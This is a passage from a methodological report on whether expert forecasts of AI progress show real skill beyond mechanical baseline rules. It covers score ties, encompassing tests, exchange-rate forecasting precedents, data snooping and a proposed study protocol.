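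Both discounts summarize what happened well, but neither is yet a null model, because their builders chose the numbers after seeing the outcomes. A range of six to 18 months is also too wide to score, since it covers everything from leaders' claims that came true on time to those that took three times as long. All the estimates for *AI 2027* fit inside it too, since progress at 65% to 90% of the predicted pace turns six months into about seven to nine.

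Later data already provide a rough test of the discount for *AI 2027*. A discount set in February 2026 from the nine months to the end of 2025 would have put progress at 65% of the scenario's pace, since those nine months covered 5.9 months of the scenario. If the overall pace by July was 75%, then 15 months had covered 11.3 months of the scenario, which leaves 5.4 for the latest six months. That is a pace of about 90% (calculated here), so the 65% rule would have been too slow for those six months. Part of the difference may reflect new measures rather than faster progress, which is a further reason to choose the measures in advance along with the number.

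The team has since used the 75% figure to forecast the future, and gets mid-2027 for AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than lose AI. That forecast could prove wrong, so it can serve as a null model from the summer of 2026 onwards. Todd's discount could also become a null model if someone doubled the delay in every dated claim that the heads of three named companies made during 2026, wrote down the criteria for resolving each claim, and published the resulting dates before any of them arrived.

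Such a rule would still contain more than a lean, because company leaders see the results of models that they haven't released.

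## What a tie with a mechanical rule shows about skill

The median expert on the monthly panel and a rule with a seven-month doubling time both forecast an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, so they will score the same whatever happens. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that the medians of people's forecasts beat the trend algorithm. This is a different kind of tie, because only the scores were close, which can happen even when the forecasts are far apart.

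### Equal scores, matching forecasts and nothing added

People tend to run together three findings:

- **Equal scores.** The group and the rule are about equally accurate.
- **Matching forecasts.** They give nearly the same probability on each question.
- **Nothing added.** For someone who already has the rule's forecasts, the group's forecasts are no further help in predicting the outcomes.

In an invented contest with four questions, AI systems pass the thresholds on the first two benchmarks and fall short on the last two.

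| Entrant | 1 (passed) | 2 (passed) | 3 (fell short) | 4 (fell short) | Brier score | Average gap from rule | Correlation with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 0.18 | | |
| Group A | 79% | 61% | 61% | 39% | 0.18 | 1 point | 1.00 |
| Group B | 60% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.18 | 20 points | 1.00 |
| Group C | 60% | 80% | 40% | 60% | 0.18 | 20 points | 0.00 |

All four entrants have the same score. Group A practically copied the rule. Group B's forecasts are all 20 points lower than the rule's, so B is more cautious but has no knowledge of its own. B and the rule tie because the rule was ten points too high on average and B was ten points too low.

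Group C is also 20 points from the rule on every question, but its forecasts contain information that the rule's don't. The rule and C each gave 60% to one benchmark that passed and one that fell short, but they gave it to different benchmarks. C's forecast and the rule's add up to 140 for each of the two benchmarks that passed and 100 for each of the two that fell short, so someone with both sets of forecasts could have separated the passes from the failures perfectly. Since B and C are equally far from the rule, the size of the gap can't be used to distinguish disposition from insight.

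Closely matching forecasts do guarantee similar scores. If two forecasts are one percentage point apart, their squared errors differ by at most 0.02. But a group can match the rule closely and still add information. If group A had moved each of the rule's forecasts one point in the right direction, to 81%, 61%, 59% and 39%, its score would have improved only to 0.17, yet the direction of the changes would have identified every outcome.

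Each finding needs its own test. An equivalence test can establish that the scores are equal. The average gap and the correlation together show whether the forecasts match, and the added-information regression shows whether the group's forecasts add anything to the rule's. *Forecast Encompassing Tests for the Expected Shortfall* (2019) sets out several linear and nonlinear versions of that regression, so it is best to pick one in advance.

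Economists use the same kind of test on recession forecasts. In *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026), standard forecasts had no significant weight when combined with those of a new method. An insignificant weight can also mean that there was too little data to measure it, so a finding that a forecast adds nothing needs as much caution as a finding that two forecasts score equally.

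### Choosing the right rule

A forecaster who ties with the trend rule might object that deciding to trust the trend took skill. The objection has some merit, because continuing the trend works well for benchmark scores but badly for exchange rates. The economist Kenneth Rogoff notes in *Comment on "Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think"* (2008) that, for exchange rates, a rule of no change is much harder to beat than one that adds the past average drift. Someone who extends the trend for benchmark scores but not for exchange rates knows when to use each rule, and neither rule includes that knowledge.

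Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, defend AI experts along similar lines. They ask why anyone should expect these experts to foresee AI progress when political experts did worse than crude extrapolation. Part of their answer is that progress has been regular in many areas of research, including computer vision and game-playing, and that experts could use these trends in their forecasts. An expert who ties with a trend rule may have done this, but so could anyone who had seen a chart of the trend.

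If choosing the rule takes insight, forecasters should be able to name their choice before the outcomes are known, and to choose well more than once. Someone picking at random between two rules has a 50% chance of picking the better one, but only about a 3% chance of doing so five times in a row. That 3% assumes the five choices are independent, and choosing the faster trend for five AI benchmarks in the same year is closer to making one choice than five.

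Someone who is good at choosing between rules should also choose well in new fields, picking the fast rule where progress turns out fast and a slower one where it doesn't. Picking the fast rule everywhere doesn't show this skill, since a person who always expects fast progress would do the same. In the 2022 tournament, the bullish side was closer on AI and further off on climate technology, though different experts answered the two sets of questions. It would also be unfair to expect a specialist in language models to know about hydrogen, so other parts of AI, such as robotics, make a fairer test.

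*Judgmental selection of forecasting models* (Petropoulos, Kourentzes and colleagues, 2018) directly tested how well people choose rules. Its 693 participants, mostly students but including 90 forecasting practitioners, chose among four standard extrapolation methods for 32 monthly data series. Half picked a method from a list. The other half only decided whether each series had a trend and whether it had a seasonal pattern, and their answers determined the method. A standard algorithm also selected a method for each series, based on how well each method fitted past data, with a penalty for complexity.

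On average, the people who looked for trends and seasons ranked the methods about as well as the algorithm, and those who picked from the list did worse. Both groups chose the worst of the four methods less often than the algorithm did. The researchers selected the series so that the algorithm would be right on half of them. It was right on only 36% of the full collection of 1,428 monthly series, so people might have compared better with it there.

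People can therefore choose rules competently, but the participants differed little in how well they did it. In the study's statistical model, lasting differences between participants had a standard deviation of 0.03 on the error measure, compared with 0.56 for differences between series. By these figures, about a third of the variance in participants' average errors over 32 series came from lasting skill (calculated here). Most of the rest was chance, so a single contest is a poor way to identify who chooses well. But the participants weren't told where the data came from, so knowledge of the subject could hardly have helped them. AI experts might differ more when choosing rules for benchmarks they know.

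### When nobody could do much better

We can also infer little about a forecaster's knowledge from a tie if the rule is already close to the best possible forecast. The best-known dispute about this concerns exchange rates. By the early 1980s, economists had several models that explained exchange rates by money supplies, incomes, interest rates and trade balances, and that fitted past data reasonably well. In *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) tested three of them on later data for the dollar against the pound, the mark, the yen and an average of currencies.

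They first fitted each model to data from March 1973 to November 1976 and forecast one, three, six and twelve months ahead. Then they repeatedly added a month of data, refitted the model and forecast again, until the data reached June 1981. They even gave the models the actual later values of money supplies, incomes and so on, which no real forecaster could have had. The models still did no better than a random walk, which here predicts that the exchange rate will stay where it is.

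It would be easy to conclude that the models contained no knowledge of exchange rates. Engel and West (2004), in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals*, showed why this doesn't follow. In many standard models, today's exchange rate depends on what people expect to happen later:

sₜ = (1 − b)(xₜ + bEₜxₜ₊₁ + b²Eₜxₜ₊₂ + …)

Here *s* is the logarithm of the exchange rate, *x* stands for the economic quantities that drive it, and Eₜ means "as expected at time *t*". The number *b*, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on the future. When *b* is close to 1, the exchange rate already reflects nearly everything people can foresee about *x*, so it moves mainly in response to news, which is unpredictable by definition.

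Suppose half of each change in *x* carries over into the next period, so *x* is fairly predictable. If *b* is 0.5, a forecaster who knows the model perfectly will have a typical error about 4% smaller than the no-change rule's. If *b* is 0.9, the advantage shrinks to about 0.2%. (Both figures were calculated for this report from a formula in Engel, Mark and West (2008), *Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think*.) Engel and West estimate that detecting the predictability would take more than 55 observations in the first case and more than 1,600 in the second. With quarterly data, 1,600 observations would take 400 years, so in any contest of realistic length a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the model would appear to tie with the rule.

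Engel and West therefore looked for evidence of knowledge elsewhere, by testing whether exchange rates help to predict the economy, as they should if they reflect what people expect of it. In quarterly data from 1974 to 2001 for the dollar against the currencies of the six other G7 countries, they found some evidence of a modest link. They also concede a rival explanation, that exchange rates nearly follow a random walk because unobserved shocks do.

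Rogoff accepts that the argument may explain why the models forecast so poorly, but says it doesn't explain why they failed even when given the actual values of the economic quantities. He attributes that failure to unstable relationships or mistakes in the models. Engel and colleagues reply that this kind of test is unreliable because rewriting a model in an equivalent algebraic form can change its score. Rogoff thinks most studies avoid that problem. He also recalls that he and Meese showed only that the random walk was no worse than the models, which seemed to forecast better than it did beyond two years.

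Much later data suggest that the tie was partly specific to the period studied. *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think* (Engel and Wu, 2024) fits a standard model, with added measures of global risk and demand for liquidity, to successive 20-year periods from 1973 onwards. The fit was poor at first but steadily improved. For 1999 to 2023, the model explains about 25% to 40% of the variance in the dollar's monthly changes against most of the major currencies studied. In tests like Meese and Rogoff's, it added nothing to the random walk in the early decades but clearly did in later ones. Engel and Wu attribute the improvement to better monetary policy, which they argue left less room for self-fulfilling expectations. Their statistical test corrects for the noise in fitting a model, and Rogoff notes that such a test can favour a model whose actual errors are larger than the random walk's.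 Even so, someone who had judged this kind of model only on the 1970s would have rejected it too early.

Engel and West's argument is about prices that reflect expectations, so in AI it covers prediction markets and company valuations. It doesn't cover benchmark records, since expecting better models next year doesn't raise scores today. Someone who thinks the trend rule is nearly unbeatable on benchmarks needs a different reason, such as the randomness of release dates.

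One way to interpret a tie between outside experts and the trend rule is to give the same questions to people who should know more, such as laboratory staff who have seen results from unreleased models. If the staff clearly beat the rule, the outside experts lacked knowledge that would have improved their forecasts. If the staff also tie with it, the outside experts' tie provides very little evidence about how much they know.

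### Rules chosen after the fact

A researcher with enough rules to choose from can find one that ties with almost any winner, as constant forecasts show. When eight of ten benchmarks pass, constant forecasts between 0% and 100% produce every score from 0.16 to 0.80. A group that scored 0.20 therefore ties with a rule that always forecasts 60% and with one that always forecasts 100%. A researcher who finds such a rule afterwards has learned nothing about the group. But a group that scores below 0.16 has beaten every constant forecast, even the best one chosen in hindsight, which is good evidence that it could tell which benchmarks were more likely to pass.

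White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, explains that anyone who searches the same data for long enough will find a forecasting model that looks good but is useless. White compares this to a newsletter swindle. The sender tells half of a mailing list that the stock market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall, then repeats this each week with only those who got the correct prediction. If the list starts with 1,024 people, 32 will have seen five correct predictions in a row after five weeks.

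White's remedy is a test that takes account of every model tried. Applied to rules and a group of people, it works roughly like this:

1. Calculate each rule's average lead over the group, and note the largest.
2. Resample the questions at random many times, keeping together those that resolve together.
3. In each resample, subtract each rule's real average lead, so that only chance variation remains, and note the largest lead among all the rules.
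4. The p-value is the share of resamples in which that largest chance lead is at least as big as the real one.

The test needs the results of every rule, including any that other researchers tried on the same data. It also tests whether any rule beat the group, and if none did, that doesn't establish a tie.

Registering a small set of rules beforehand and reporting all of them is simpler. Small differences between rules can matter, even between versions of "no change". *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025), a paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, compares models with a rule that repeats last month's average rate. For one-month-ahead forecasts of exchange rates against a single currency, models that used end-of-month rates had a median error 23% smaller than the rule's. Models that used monthly averages did no better than the rule. The improvement evidently came from newer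 data, which a no-change rule could also use by repeating the end-of-month rate.

People's forecasts raise the same problem, because researchers can combine them in many ways. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) traces a popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30% to a comparison that used the Good Judgment Project's most accurate way of combining forecasts, picked afterwards from about 20. The comparison also included ordinary forecasters as well as superforecasters. The researchers who made it replied that several of the project's other methods were within 2% of the best one. That is a good answer to the charge of picking a lucky method, and they could give it only because they had looked at the alternatives.

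### Rules fitted to a boom

Registering a rule in advance doesn't help much if its numbers come from the same boom in which the contest takes place. In the earlier example, nine of ten benchmarks pass their thresholds in a fast year and three do in a slow one. The always-fast rule and three invented groups all give 80% on every question in the fast year.

| Entrant | Forecasts in the slow year | Score, fast year | Score, slow year |
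|---|---|---|---|
| Always-fast rule | 80% on all ten | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Group with a fast lean | 80% on all ten | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Group that notices the slowdown | 40% on all ten | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Group that knows the benchmarks | 80% on the three that pass, 20% on the rest | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Only the slow year distinguishes the three groups, and it also separates knowledge of the general pace from knowledge of particular benchmarks. So the fast year both improves the rule's score and makes the rule seem to account for everything the groups know.

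A boom can also make people look more skilled than they are, especially those who made the boldest forecasts. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. People who often make extreme forecasts will be closest when something extreme happens and far off the rest of the time. Denrell and Fang studied three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation in the Wall Street Journal. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the forecasters who had big successes by going against the consensus had the worst long-term records.

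This is a reason to be cautious about anyone whose reputation rests on predicting one surprising year of AI progress, though it doesn't prove that they were lucky. Interest rates and inflation rise and fall, whereas an AI boom might last for many years, and someone who expected it for good reasons would keep being right.

### Evidence that separates disposition from insight

The most useful questions are those on which the rules give different probabilities. Suppose the true chance that a benchmark passes its threshold is 80%, and one rule gives that probability. A second rule that gives 70% will have a Brier score worse by 0.01 on average, and that difference would reach two standard errors only after about 256 independent questions. If the second rule gives 20%, the average difference is 0.36 and about seven questions are enough. A contest full of questions on which every rule gives roughly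 the same probability will produce ties whatever the forecasters know.

Good candidates include benchmarks that are close to their ceilings or have stalled for a year. On these, an always-fast rule predicts large gains and a trend rule with a ceiling doesn't.

Broken trends are even more informative, because a trend rule can't predict them. Organisers can ask forecasters about them directly. Suppose a trend rule gives an 80% range for each of 20 benchmarks, with a 10% chance of a result above the range. People forecast the chance that each benchmark will finish above its range, and four of the 20 do.

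- Someone who says 10% every time, as the rule implies, scores 0.17.
- Someone with a fast lean who says 30% every time also scores 0.17.
- Someone who says 50% for the four that break upwards and 10% for the rest scores 0.06.

Leaning toward breaks gains nothing in this example because 30% is as far above the true frequency of 20% as 10% is below it. It would help in a year with more breaks, but a forecaster who could tell which benchmarks would break would still do better.

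Testing skill also requires subjects where fast progress did not happen. Without them, being bullish never hurts a forecaster's score. The climate questions of 2022 happened to serve this purpose, and the 2025 survey had a few such measures, since its respondents expected too much progress on some and too little on others.

Slow periods are harder to include because nobody can schedule one, and AI benchmarks haven't had one lately. Slow subjects are a partial substitute, but they can't show whether people would notice a general slowdown in AI. Testing that requires repeating the contest over several years. Engel and colleagues warn similarly about their own results, because exchange-rate models that fitted well in some periods have often failed as more data came in.

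### A short study protocol

A study along these lines could have six steps.

1. **Questions.** Write questions for at least two separate years. Cover parts of AI that have moved fast, parts that have moved slowly and at least one other technology. Favour questions on which the rules' forecasts differ by 30 points or more.
2. **Rules.** Register four: no change, a base rate, a trend rule and an always-fast rule. Publish the code, the data, the information date and every number, including the size of the lean and the years it came from.
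3. **Forecasts.** Collect people's forecasts with the same information date. Then show them the rules' forecasts, ask which rule they trust on each question, and let them submit a revised forecast as a separate entry.
4. **Analysis plan.** Before any outcome is known, fix the scoring formula, the margin for a tie, the form of the regression, and whether the comparison is with individuals or with the group's median.
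5. **Results.** For every rule, report the difference in scores with its interval, the average gap and correlation between the forecasts, and the weight on people's forecasts in the regression.
6. **Repetition.** Run the same rules in the following year. They can take in new data, but only in the way that the registration describes.

Organisers can test people's claim that they know when to extrapolate by asking which rule they trust on each question. They can then score the forecasts from the rules each person chose and compare the result with using a single rule throughout. Asking before showing the rules' forecasts also matters, because people who have seen the trend forecast may copy it.

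The margin largely determines how many questions the study needs. Doubling it from 0.05 to 0.10 would cut the number in the earlier example from 290 to about 73, but scores of 0.08 and 0.17 would then count as a tie.

### Reading the results

In this table, a tie means one that an equivalence test has established.

| Result | Justified conclusion | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| The group beats all four rules | It knew something that none of the rules used | Whether a better rule would catch up, and whether the lead will last |
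| It ties with the trend rule and beats the rest | It was about as accurate as a fitted curve, which costs less | Whether it has knowledge that would improve the curve, and whether it chose well when to trust the trend |
| It ties only with the always-fast rule and beats the rest | A uniform lean would have been enough to earn its score | Whether it had good reasons for the lean, and how it would do in a slow period |
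| It loses to all four | Anyone who needs a forecast should prefer the rules to the group's raw numbers | Whether a bias or random error hides real knowledge |

Beating all four rules is the strongest result, but it shows little if even the best of them is weak. The nuclear experts, for example, only had to beat rules that treated every country alike.

By itself, a tie with the trend rule shouldn't count against the group. If the regression gives the group's forecasts a clear positive weight, combining them with the rule's should give better forecasts than either alone, and the group is worth keeping. If the weight is close to zero and precisely measured, the organisers can do without the group's forecasts, at least for questions like these.

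A group that ties only with the always-fast rule might still deserve credit for expecting fast progress when others didn't. That credit depends on whether the group stated its expectation in advance and whether it can tell when to abandon it. One year of fast progress isn't enough to test the second condition.

If a group loses to all the rules but gave higher probabilities to the events that happened than to those that didn't, correcting the general level of its probabilities may still produce a useful forecast. The correction has to be estimated on one set of questions and tested on another, or it will be one more rule chosen after the fact.

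A group must pass four separate tests to count as beating all four rules, so adding rules makes that result harder to reach by luck. Adding rules also makes a false tie with at least one of them more likely. With four equivalence tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false tie could be as high as 20%. Testing each at the 1.25% level lowers that maximum to 5% but requires more questions.

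The most likely result of a small contest is that it establishes neither a difference nor a tie, a case the table doesn't include. The organisers should then report that the comparison is undecided and add questions in the next round.
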